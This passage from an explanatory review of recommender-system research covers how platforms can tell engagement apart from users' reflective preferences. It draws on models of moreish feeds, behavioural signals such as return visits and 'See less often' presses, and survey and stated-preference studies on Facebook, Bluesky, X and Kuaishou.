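A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model the gap is p/(1 − p), so an average of one unwanted item per session implies p is 0.5. But the platform shouldn't try to minimize this gap, because a user who never opens the app has no gap, and in the example where v rises with p, the best feed for the user leaves her with one unwanted item. Counting how many people visit at all is a further check, since moreish content can lengthen visits while driving some users away.

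### Autoplay, breaks and menus

Autoplay raises p because it takes away a stopping point, and this matters more when p is already high. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about a seventh of an unwanted item to the average session, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. The same feature can be harmless on one feed and a serious problem on another. If a platform finds that autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

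Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low p, low v and high q, since it doesn't satisfy anyone's wish for content. They show that mixing items from different sources averages their parameters, so the effect of breaks is easy to calculate. If one item in ten is replaced with a break whose p and v are 0 and whose q is almost 1, sessions on a feed of good but very moreish content (v = 2, q = 0.9, p = 0.9) fall from 19 items to 15.4, and utility rises from 1 to 4.6. On the milder feed in the table's second row, the same breaks cut utility from 1 to 0.07, because they interrupt a user who mostly wanted to be there. These figures are based on a break taking as long as a post, and a reminder that the user can dismiss in a second would do less harm. Kleinberg and colleagues expect breaks to make little difference where content isn't moreish.

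Menus of suggested videos force the user to choose, which interrupts the impulse to carry on, but the thumbnails can tempt her too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting her, a menu of five has a 41% chance and a menu of ten 65%. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options. A platform that chooses how many videos to suggest based on session length will tend to show too many. But in one of the paper's examples, the user watches less and is better off with a longer menu, because the risk of getting drawn in makes her choosier about what she starts.

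### How much depends on the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit the model to data from any real feed, and they leave the properties of content on existing platforms as an open question. A platform can't use the model's numbers to work out how moreish its posts are. The argument that session length is ambiguous depends on very little of the model's detail, but the more striking results, such as zero utility and sudden quitting, depend on more of it.

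In the model, each item is drawn independently from a fixed mix of content, whereas real rankers put the highest-scoring posts first. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a session is short compared with the pool of eligible posts, so the mix hardly changes while the user scrolls. That seems right for a feed drawn from millions of strangers' posts but doubtful for one limited to posts from a few dozen friends. The reply also doesn't cover a ranker that adjusts to what the user has just watched, which could raise p during the session. The user in the model also doesn't change from one day to the next, so the model can't represent habits like those in the *Digital Addiction* experiment.

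The impulsive self is also extremely short-sighted. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that the standard dual-self model, in which the short-run self cares only about the current period, is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, because adding periods in which nothing happens changes its predictions. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about what comes next. The feed model may have a similar weakness, since its predictions depend on whether a ten-minute video counts as one item or as ten chances to leave.

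Sudden quitting depends partly on the assumption that interest ends all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version where each item is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Say the first item is worth 3, each later one is worth a tenth less than the last, and W is 1. As p rises from 0 to 0.9, the last item the user would choose to see moves from the eleventh to the fifth, because she tries to leave before she gets hooked. The average session still grows from 11 items to 14. Session length no longer rises smoothly, though. It drops each time she decides to leave one item earlier, so a platform would get some warning before she quit.

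The user must also judge correctly what a visit is worth to her on average, though she needn't know p, q or v. If she misjudges it, engagement ranking can push her utility below zero. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.8 expects 11 items and a utility of 1, gets 14 items and a utility of −2, and keeps coming back as long as she keeps making the mistake. The control group's 4% overshoot in the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that most errors are smaller than that. But an engagement-maximising feed takes the user to the point of quitting, where even a small underestimate makes her utility negative. If she expects 12 items there and gets 4% more, her utility is about −0.5.

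The model also takes W as given, but W is lower for a user whose friends are all on the app, as may be the case for the students caught in the TikTok trap. If W falls from 1 to 0.8 in the example, the platform can raise p from 2/3 to 5/6 and lengthen her sessions to 15 items before she quits. Her utility is still zero, but it is measured against a worse alternative.

The model's conclusions depend most on the assumption that only the reflective self's view counts as welfare, which Kleinberg and colleagues adopt as a convention and don't argue for. Any pleasure the impulsive self takes in an unwanted item is ignored, so the user loses the whole of W on each one. If that pleasure counted, and were worth as much as whatever else she might have done, she would lose nothing on unwanted items and long sessions would be harmless. The *Digital Addiction* estimates are much closer to this second case,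 since they imply a loss of less than 30 cents for each unwanted hour. The feed model therefore probably exaggerates the loss from a typical unwanted minute, though it may be about right for people who look up after an hour and can't remember anything they saw.

Shefrin and Thaler had noticed that models of this kind need a judgement about which preference is right. They describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. Knowing this gives him no reason to buy fish unless his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. A man who always orders too much when hungry is different, because he recognises the bias himself and wants to correct it.

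Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, object to economists using the earliest self's preferences as the measure of welfare. That approach can imply that smokers would be better off with high cigarette taxes even if they would vote against them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, a policy makes a person better off only if she would choose it, and they look for evidence of temptation in the choices she makes before it arrives. To apply this to feeds, a platform would let users choose today how their feed will be ranked tomorrow. If a user picks the less tempting feed, the platform can use her choice as evidence without assuming that her reflective self is the one that counts.

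## Reading reflective preferences from behaviour

A user who chooses today how her feed will be ranked tomorrow is still revealing her preferences through behaviour. Platforms already record other behaviour that may show what people want on reflection better than clicks do, such as what they save for later, what they do slowly, whether they come back, and when they press a button to complain. These records are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms should work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind behind it, because people can click mindlessly.

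### Films chosen in advance

Customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post company, kept a ranked list of films they wanted to see. For a flat monthly fee they could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, and whenever they returned one, the company sent the next film on the list. Customers therefore chose what to rent days ahead, but chose what to watch on the evening itself. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, compared the two choices using four months of records from 2006, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals.

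The researchers paid 145 Americans to rate films on how much people feel they should watch them and how much they want to. They used those ratings to predict a score for every film in the Quickflix catalogue from features such as the film's genre and age. Documentaries were the strongest "should" films.

Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. A film one standard deviation further towards the "should" end stayed in the home about 2% longer. At the extremes, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes returned two films in the reverse of the order they had ranked them in. They did this 13.3% of the time when they had ranked the worthier film higher, and 11.3% of the time when they had ranked the more tempting one higher.

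Most of these reversals must have had other causes, since they were almost as common when the tempting film came first. A platform that treated every departure from a plan as a lapse would usually be wrong. Milkman and colleagues think the two-point gap understates the effect, because in many pairs the second disc arrived after the customer had watched the first.

People might also sensibly hold on to a documentary until an evening when they are in the mood for it. But Milkman and colleagues found that the pattern weakened as customers rented more films, by more than a third for each standard deviation of experience, and they argue that people wouldn't unlearn a sensible habit. However, experienced customers may have learned how rarely they are in the mood. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the other film had been more appealing at the time,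 and 31.4% said they were waiting for the right mood.

Morewedge and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones, but it studied rentals by Quickflix customers, not streaming on Netflix. On a feed, the nearest equivalents to the rental list are saving a video for later and following an account. Both are weaker evidence than a rental, because each film took up one of a Quickflix customer's three slots, while saving a video doesn't require giving anything up. Someone may save lectures because she likes to think of herself as a person who watches lectures. The rental data also can't show whether customers were glad to have watched the documentary.

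### Slower choices

People who act without thinking can show prejudices that they wouldn't endorse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, used this to test whether slower behaviour is a better guide to what people want. In their model, a post is worth u to a user, but if its author belongs to a different social group, the user responds as if it were worth u × (1 − b), where the bias b is larger when the user acts fast. An algorithm trained on fast behaviour should therefore rank such posts lower than the user would want.

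In their first laboratory experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers attached recommenders' names at random, so the race and gender a name suggested were unrelated to the film. People under time pressure were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people who had plenty of time. A ranker trained on the rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for a ranker trained on the unhurried choices.

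A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't reproduce this in people's choices. The own-group preference was 0.5 points with time pressure and 0.8 without, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The ranker trained on rushed choices was again more biased, at 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the ranker trained on unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues explain that a ranker averages over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to see. But a ranker can also magnify a chance pattern in its training data, so this experiment adds little support.

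They then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users report thinking somewhat harder about whom to add. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and went through the first 60 items in their feed, rating how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. They found no such difference in the friend suggestions shown to 436 users. The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, with religion in place of race, although that sample was too small to rule out a modest bias in friend suggestions.

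For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on. On this measure, Facebook's ranking was closer to what users said they wanted than their reactions and comments were.

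The Facebook comparison fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in much more than the speed of the choices behind them, and outsiders can't see what data either one uses. The researchers also used different measures for the two. They asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they asked how familiar the person was, and users may know someone without welcoming the suggestion.

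Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate what people would do on reflection by comparing a fast behaviour with a slower one. In an invented example, a type of post scores 70 for hover time and 90 for sharing frequency, on the same scale. If hovering distorts the score three times as much as sharing does, the undistorted score is 100. It would be 110 if hovering distorted the score twice as much, and 95 if five times as much. A survey can show that people share more deliberately than they hover, but it can't easily measure the ratio of the distortions.

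The method also assumes that the two behaviours differ only in how automatic they are. But people may have reasons they would fully endorse both for lingering over a friend's bad news and for not sharing it. Slow behaviour also isn't always reflective, since an angry reply takes longer to write than a like takes to tap.

### Return visits

A misleading headline can get a user to click today but make them less likely to return next week. Building on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who worked at Meta, propose inferring what users value from when they come back, while ignoring how long they stay or which posts they like. They start from the dual-self feed model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users either keep visiting or quit, and instead let the rate of visits rise and fall.

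Their tool is a point process, a statistical model of events scattered through time. They use a self-exciting kind, called a Hawkes process, in which each event makes another more likely for a while. For one user, the formula is

visit rate now = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and t is the time since a given past visit. That visit triggers a₁ further visits on average through impulse and a₂ through the value she got from it. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁ and the value effect at rate b₂. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

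In their simulations b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If time runs in days and a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, then just after a session impulse adds four times as much to the visit rate as value does. The two are equal after about 11 hours. After a day, value adds five times as much as impulse, and after two days about a hundred times as much. Visits within a few hours are therefore the best evidence about impulse, and visits days later are the best evidence about value.

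In the model, each post has a list of known features, and the user has two unknown sets of tastes, one that determines a₁ and one that determines a₂. The platform estimates both sets from when she visits and which posts she saw, then ranks posts using only the set that determines a₂.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two sets of tastes, if the model is right and some conditions hold. The effects must fade at different speeds, and the user must have seen a wide enough variety of posts. The content of a session also can't depend on the timing of her earlier visits. A platform that saves its most tempting posts for people who have been away for a week would break the last condition.

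The experiments used simulated users whose visits came from the same model, and who saw posts picked at random. The method recovered their tastes, and ranking by estimated value gave them much more value than ranking by engagement did. This shows that the calculation works for people who behave as the model assumes. The method needs a great deal of data, though. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to 16,000 visits at a time, all by one simulated user, and someone who opens an app ten times a day would take more than four years to make that many visits. They suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would help if those users also value the same things.

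### When habit looks like value

People also return out of habit, which the formula leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. Their method counts whatever brings people back after an impulse has faded as value, and that includes habit. At the rate estimated from the *Digital Addiction* experiment, habit loses half its strength in about 12 days, while the impulse in the simulations is almost gone after two days.

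This distorts the ranking because some posts build more habit than others. If all posts built it equally, every estimate would rise and the order would stay the same. But habit grows with use, so posts that keep people scrolling build more of it. Suppose a user sees a lot of outrage clips, scrolls for longer than she meant to, and for the next few weeks opens the app more often without thinking about it. Because the extra visits follow sessions full of outrage clips, a target meant to screen out impulse counts the clips as something she values. The platform then shows her more of them, which strengthens the habit.

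Return visits can mislead in other ways. The students in the TikTok trap keep coming back because their friends do. A good post can also make further visits unnecessary, as when someone finds a flat and stops reading the listings. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also models feed use as a point process. In that model, visits become more frequent when posts are good enough, but interest declines with extended use, so a drop in visits may mean that a user has had too much of something she likes.

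Return visits are therefore more useful for detecting clickbait, which disappoints people quickly, than for detecting habit-forming content. Morewedge and colleagues point out that comparing new users with experienced ones can help to reveal habit. They also cite an experiment in which people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards. A platform could give more weight to what people look for after a long absence, when most of the habit has faded, though these people may be unusual and a notification may have brought them back.

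### A rare signal as an anchor

Some behaviour needs less interpretation. Twitter users could press "See less often" on a notification, and they had few obvious reasons to do that to one they valued. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used this button as an anchor, a signal whose meaning they assumed and used to interpret all the others. Their data covered three days of interactions with notifications that an algorithm had chosen to send, such as news that several accounts had liked a tweet.

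They assumed that nobody presses the button on a notification she values. In the simplest case, the anchor then works like this:

share not valued, given a behaviour = (rate of presses given that behaviour) / (rate of presses on all unvalued notifications)

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and on 0.1% of the notifications that led them to retweet (these numbers are also invented). Then users valued 95% of the notifications that led to a retweet. Few people ever press the button, but with enough users there are enough presses to estimate how strongly a retweet, reply or click indicates that a user valued the notification.

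This simple version failed on Twitter's data, where it put the chance that a user valued a notification at zero for almost every behaviour. People often open a notification to find out what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose they press the button on 6% of the unvalued notifications they open. A press rate of 2% among all opened notifications then means that a third were unvalued, whereas an assumed rate of 2% for unvalued notifications would imply that all of them were. Adding this link between opening a notification and pressing the button to a fuller version of the model raised the estimated chance that a user valued a notification from 0.32 to 0.65 if she had clicked on it, and from 0.57 to 0.93 if she had replied.

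The finished model can also account for combinations of behaviour, which a weighted sum of separate actions can't. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user came from a notification on the phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked (0.64).

Milli and colleagues tested the model by checking whether its estimates came out in a sensible order. They did, but the researchers had added the link to opening and clicking after an earlier version gave implausible results, so the final order does not independently confirm the model. The estimates also depend on comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen, and on the assumption that users valued none of the random ones. The researchers warn that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, people might click more on its choices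 for reasons other than value. The comparison could then reintroduce the bias that the anchor was meant to remove.

The choice of anchor matters even more. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favourite" button because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. "See less often" is clearer, but people press it while they are using the app, in the same frame of mind as when they click. Someone who enjoys outrage clips at the time and regrets them later has no reason to press it, so the model would count the clips as valued. The researchers propose checking the inferred values against surveys of what content users say they value, but they did not do this in their study.

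## Asking users what they want on reflection

If a user watches outrage clips at night and regrets it the next morning, her behaviour on the app doesn't show the regret. The platform could ask her, but two reasonable questions about the same clip can get opposite answers.

### Choosing the question

A platform can ask about one post, a whole session or a user's general values. Answers about one post are the easiest to use because each concerns a specific item, so a model can learn to predict them. However, they don't capture how users feel about the combination of posts. A user may be glad she saw each of thirty jokes and still think that thirty was too many. If the platform asks about the session, she can say that, or that she stayed too long, but her answer doesn't identify which posts to rank differently.

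Users can answer questions about their general values away from the app, and their answers apply even to posts that nobody has rated. Someone then has to interpret those answers to rank posts. For example, a user who asks for "important news" hasn't said whether that includes an election in another country.

A user asked before she opens the app isn't tempted yet, but she doesn't know what the posts will be. Just after a post, she knows what it was but is still in the frame of mind in which she clicked. By the next day the temptation has gone, but she has forgotten much of the post. Morewedge and colleagues point out that algorithms learn what people prefer at the moment of choice, but not what they prefer in foresight or hindsight. Preferences in foresight and hindsight can also differ, as when someone dreads a long article about her pension and is glad afterwards that she read it.

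"Do you want more of this?" is close to the decision a ranking system has to make, but it is about future posts rather than the current one. A user who learns from her feed that an old friend has died may say that the post was worth her time but that she doesn't want more like it. To answer "Was this worth your time?", she has to compare the post with whatever else she might have been doing. This question favours very short posts, since she may find almost any joke worth the two seconds it takes to read without thinking an hour of jokes is a good use of her time. "Would you want this in your ideal feed?" measures reflective preference most directly, but it also encourages her to describe the person she would like to be.

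With ordinary ratings, people can approve of everything. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) avoided this by giving each participant ten coins to divide among eight posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Giving a coin to one post left fewer for the others, much as showing one post in a feed leaves less room for others.

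They also asked people to arrange a feed for someone else. People may be more honest about what a stranger should see, because the answer doesn't reflect on their own habits. But this is a different question from what they want for themselves, since a person can sincerely think that 18-year-olds should see more science and still want none in her own feed.

### Curating a feed for an invented person

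Kim and colleagues recruited American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided their coins among eight different posts of the same kinds. They gave more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, as rated by NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets on journalistic practice. But in the one-minute feed, they had engaged with both about equally.

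Twenty of them then had an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three invented people (a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative), discussed what that person's feed should be like, and then ranked 15 posts, discarding any they didn't want. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. On average, the participants' feeds overlapped with that ranking less than randomly generated feeds did. If participants had ignored popularity, the overlap would have been about the same as for random feeds, so they must have tended to move popular posts down or discard them.

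The study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. They excluded only four people for this reason and kept 34, but that is weak evidence that the gap is common, because the criterion was easy to meet. A participant counted as having a gap if she engaged with low-quality news in the first feed and later gave that kind of post no more than one coin. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an average score. The two tasks also used different posts, and some people may have reacted to one particular post without caring for others of its kind.

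The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone. A feed personalised to each participant might have been closer to what they wanted, or tempted them more.

Participants talked most about balance and accuracy. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness, and only five mentioned entertainment. This is less surprising because the interviewers' script listed diversity, trustworthiness and educational value among the values to discuss before the participant arranged any posts. The invented person may have reduced the pressure to look good, but the interviewers had already suggested what a good answer might contain.

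Two of the twenty participants ranked posts the way they thought a company would to keep people on the site. Another two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and they ended up with something like the engagement ranking. This second problem affects any system that relies on stated values, because people can know what they want in general and still be unable to tell which posts fit.

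### Instructions with gaps in them

Language models can now rank posts by a written description, so a platform could let each user describe the feed she wants. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested how well people do this. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like, and a language model then picked matching posts from a set of up to 20,000 taken from Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds.

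Participants left out details that mattered a great deal to them when they wrote their descriptions. One asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. This participant wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, but hadn't thought to say so. Another asked for news about "my community" without saying where it was. Popowski and colleagues connect this with research on planning, which finds that people picture a plan going well and overlook how it could go wrong.

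Every participant then made a second attempt. The researchers randomly assigned some to an interview with a language model. The interview covered the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, and included examples from the model. The others got a written list of things to consider and revised their descriptions alone. Participants then saw the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side, without being told which was which.

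| Second attempt | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written list | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The written list covered much the same material as the interview but made no reliable difference, so a reminder to think about tone and topics isn't enough. People seem to need someone to ask them about particular cases. Participants also rated individual posts in the interview feed modestly better, liking 56% and disliking 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for their first attempt.

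Almost three in ten users still preferred the feed based on the description they wrote without help. Some found the interview feed repetitive. One asked for Star Wars posts both times but got fewer after the interview, apparently because the extra requirements diluted the main one. A limited stock of posts makes this worse, since few posts can satisfy a long list of conditions.

In one case, the interview turned a two-sentence request for unbiased, well-sourced news into a page of rules, with penalties for emojis and words in capitals. The participant probably didn't have a view on all of this beforehand. She may have done her reflecting during the interview, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But it gives whoever writes the interviewer's examples some influence over what she ends up wanting.

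### Recognising a feed built from stated values

Even if people can't foresee what their instructions leave out, they might be able to tell whether a feed follows those instructions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from people's own "For You" feeds on X. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values from a standard list in cultural psychology, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The ranker then multiplied each score by a weight between −1 and 1 that the user had chosen for that value, and added up the results. Engagement rankers also compute a weighted sum, but they use predicted actions instead of values, and the user doesn't choose the weights. A post that scores 6 for caring gains 6 points if the user set that weight to 1, and loses 6 if they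 set it to −1.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed each participant two unlabelled feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value the participant held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They would score about the same if they could tell the feeds apart half the time and guessed otherwise. They identified the feed ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with the one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

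In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Allowing for lucky guesses, the second group could tell in fewer than a quarter of cases. A user with several values in mind would therefore find it hard to notice if a platform ignored her settings.

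People can recognise a feed without preferring it. Someone might correctly pick out the feed full of caring posts but find it cloying. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. The low correlation shows that the two rankings have different targets, but it doesn't show that the new order is better, because a random shuffle would also be unrelated to X's order.

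For participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was only 0.39. Some of the mismatch must be noise, but some makes sense, since a person may care a great deal about public safety and not want to read about crime every evening. A platform that asks users what they value in life shouldn't assume they want to see the same things in their feeds.

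### Prompting people to choose their news sources

None of these answers changed what participants later saw on their own accounts. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran an experiment in which the choices were real. In early 2025 they recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users who followed at least one news page and agreed to let the researchers see which ones they followed.

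Participants first marked their ideal mix of news on a grid, with political slant on one axis and reliability on the other. This was a question about general values, and participants needed some teaching to answer it. Only 67% passed a comprehension test about slant on the first attempt, and the researchers removed the 11% who twice failed a test on either slant or reliability.

On average, people followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than the mix they said they wanted. The gap in slant was about as large as the gap between MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and the gap in reliability was about as large as the gap between the *Huffington Post* and the *Times*.

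Few participants had chosen their pages with any care. Only 28% said they usually found pages by searching for them, while the rest followed pages that someone had shared or Facebook had recommended. Seventy per cent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed, and of those who thought they could, only 8% named the right one. This weakens the argument, which an economist who trusts behaviour would make, that the pages are a better guide to what people want than the grid, which shows what they like to claim.

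About a week later, the researchers showed some participants a list of 12 news outlets they didn't follow and up to 12 that they did, each with a button to follow or unfollow it on their real Facebook account. The researchers didn't pay or encourage participants to make changes. In one group, which also got no new information about the outlets, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one.

If people had already been following the pages they wanted, a list of buttons should have made little difference. Effort can't easily explain the response, since following a page on Facebook takes about three seconds, which the authors estimate is worth no more than 2.5 cents of a participant's time.

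Another group received reliability ratings for the same outlets but no buttons. Its members added an average of 0.09 pages each, compared with 1.90 in the group that received buttons but no ratings.

The changes moved people towards the ideals they had marked a week earlier, and the new mix was still in place four weeks later. The groups with buttons became less partisan mainly by adding outlets from the other side, whose share of the pages they followed more than tripled. People acted on their original answers when it was easy to, which makes those answers harder to dismiss as insincere.

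People were less able to act on their wish for reliable news. The buttons alone didn't consistently improve the reliability of the pages they followed, probably because people can't judge reliability well. The correlation between how reliable participants thought their pages were and NewsGuard's ratings was only 0.19, compared with 0.61 for slant. When Braghieri and colleagues put the reliability ratings next to the buttons, average reliability rose by 0.21 standard deviations. Platforms that ask users what they want may therefore also need to give them information about the content, such as reliability ratings.

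The list also had a large influence. In the following four weeks, only 6.3% of the group with buttons and no ratings added a news outlet that wasn't on it. The researchers' simulations show that participants didn't pick at random, but people who saw a different 12 outlets would have ended up with different news. The sample was older, more female and more educated than Facebook users in general. The experiment changed which pages people followed but didn't change how Facebook ranked the posts.

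### How far to trust the answers

Many people would rather tell a researcher that they want science than that they want gossip. This tendency to give the answer that looks good is called social desirability bias, and it is most dangerous for questions about an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it by never labelling a post as divisive or low-quality and by asking about an invented person.

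Braghieri and colleagues also tested whether participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Before making their choices, one group withdrew the researchers' permission to see their pages, and the researchers asked for permission to look back only weeks later. The effects were similar in the matching group, whose choices the researchers could see. Participants may still have wanted to look good to themselves, like the user who saves lectures she never watches. But the choices weren't only for show, since among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, following an outlet through the list more than doubled the chance that they visited it in the next month.

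Users' answers also depend on how a platform asks. In the feed-description experiment, people who had been interviewed rated posts from their first attempt lower than people who had worked from the written list. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them more exacting. They may also have rated the first feed lower because they were comparing it with a better one. Either way, satisfaction ratings can fall when a platform changes its survey but not its feed, so platforms should compare ratings only between users who answered the same questions in the same setting.

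Mood is a harder problem because it can be a legitimate reason to want something different. Morewedge and colleagues describe users who value learning about the economy and the climate but feel that sport and entertainment are all they can manage after work. Such a user might ask for economics on a Saturday morning and click on football on a Tuesday night, with both choices reflecting what she wants at the time. Asking her about a specific occasion ("on a weekday evening, what would you like to see?") would serve her better than asking about her ideal feed in general.

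Asking the same person again after a few weeks helps to distinguish a settled view from a passing one. If her answers vary widely, the platform should give each one little weight or average several. Kim and colleagues made a rough check of this kind and found that participants' coins agreed better with the feeds they arranged within about a week than with the engagement ranking. But consistent answers aren't necessarily sincere, since a flattering self-image may be one of the most stable things a survey can measure.

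Morewedge and colleagues object that people often can't explain their preferences. This is a serious problem for a platform that asks users to write rules or to weigh 19 values. It matters less if the platform asks for a verdict, such as which of two feeds a user would rather have, and uses a model to infer the reasons. Many of Popowski's participants couldn't describe the feed they wanted but could pick the better of two when they saw them. But a quick verdict may come from the same impulse as a click, which is a reason to ask for it some time after the session.

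The most informative check is to compare what people ask for with what they think after getting it. Suppose a user asks for more explainers, sees them for a week, and scrolls past half of them. If she then says she wants to keep them, the platform has good reason to discount the scrolling. If she asks for fewer, her original request was probably aspirational.

In the feed-description experiment, a short version of this test, people disliked 28% of the posts that a model had chosen to fit their own descriptions. The model and the stock of posts partly explain this. But people disliked fewer posts in the interview feeds, which came from the same model and stock, so the descriptions also explain part of it.

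The Facebook experiment comes closer to the full test. Participants stated an ideal, moved towards it when they had the chance, and four weeks later reported more trust in and satisfaction with the news they saw on Facebook than the control group did. The group with buttons and no ratings dropped out before that last survey at a different rate from the control group, which makes the comparison of satisfaction somewhat less certain. People can also judge too generously in hindsight, since they like to think they spent their time well. But when someone wants the same thing before and after, and only her clicks differ, it is hard to argue that the clicks show what she really wants.

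## Turning a few survey answers into scores for every post

A survey answer is about one post seen by one person, but a ranker needs a score for every post it might show to anyone. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

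Platforms that rank by surveys therefore use the few answers they get to train a model that predicts the rest. Before training, they choose which views to ask about and correct for who replies. Afterward, they check the model's predictions, add them to the ranking formula and test the new feed on live users.

### Which views to ask about

Much of what outsiders know about this practice comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which describes a day-long workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. Many of its claims are anonymous and impossible to check, but companies rarely disclose this much. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues point out that surveys have the advantage of letting the platform choose whom to ask. A small share of users produces most likes and replies, but a random survey can also reach people who never like or reply to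 anything.

In practice the sample is often less random than it sounds. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its midpoint, so that people judge something they have seen. As a result, nobody rates the long videos they swipe away after three seconds, though the ranker still has to score them. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes surveys that appeared at random whether the user had watched the video or skipped it.

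A platform that samples post views at random will also survey heavy users more often. Someone who sees 500 posts a day is ten times as likely to be asked as someone who sees 50. That is appropriate if the platform wants the average view to be worthwhile, but it has to weight each person equally if it wants the average user to be satisfied.

### Correcting for who replies

In an invented example, a platform surveys 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 light users, and the heavy users are more willing to reply but less satisfied.

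| Group | Surveyed | Replies | Satisfied | Weight per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 200 (40%) | 10 |
| Light users | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 70 (70%) | 50 |

Of the 600 people who replied, 270 (45%) were satisfied. But 500 of the 600 were heavy users, who made up only half of the people surveyed. To correct for this, the platform weights each reply by 1 divided by its group's reply rate, so each heavy user's reply counts for 10 people and each light user's for 50. The satisfied group included 200 heavy users and 70 light users, so the weighted figure is (200 × 10 + 70 × 50) / 10,000, or 55%.

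Real platforms estimate a reply rate for each person rather than for two groups. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok trained a separate model to predict whether a user will submit a given survey, and weighted each answer by 1 over that probability. One of the most useful inputs was how many surveys the user had submitted before.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. If ten of the light users who replied had answered differently, the result would move by five percentage points, compared with one point for ten heavy users. The 600 replies in the example give an estimate only about as precise as 333 equally weighted replies would.

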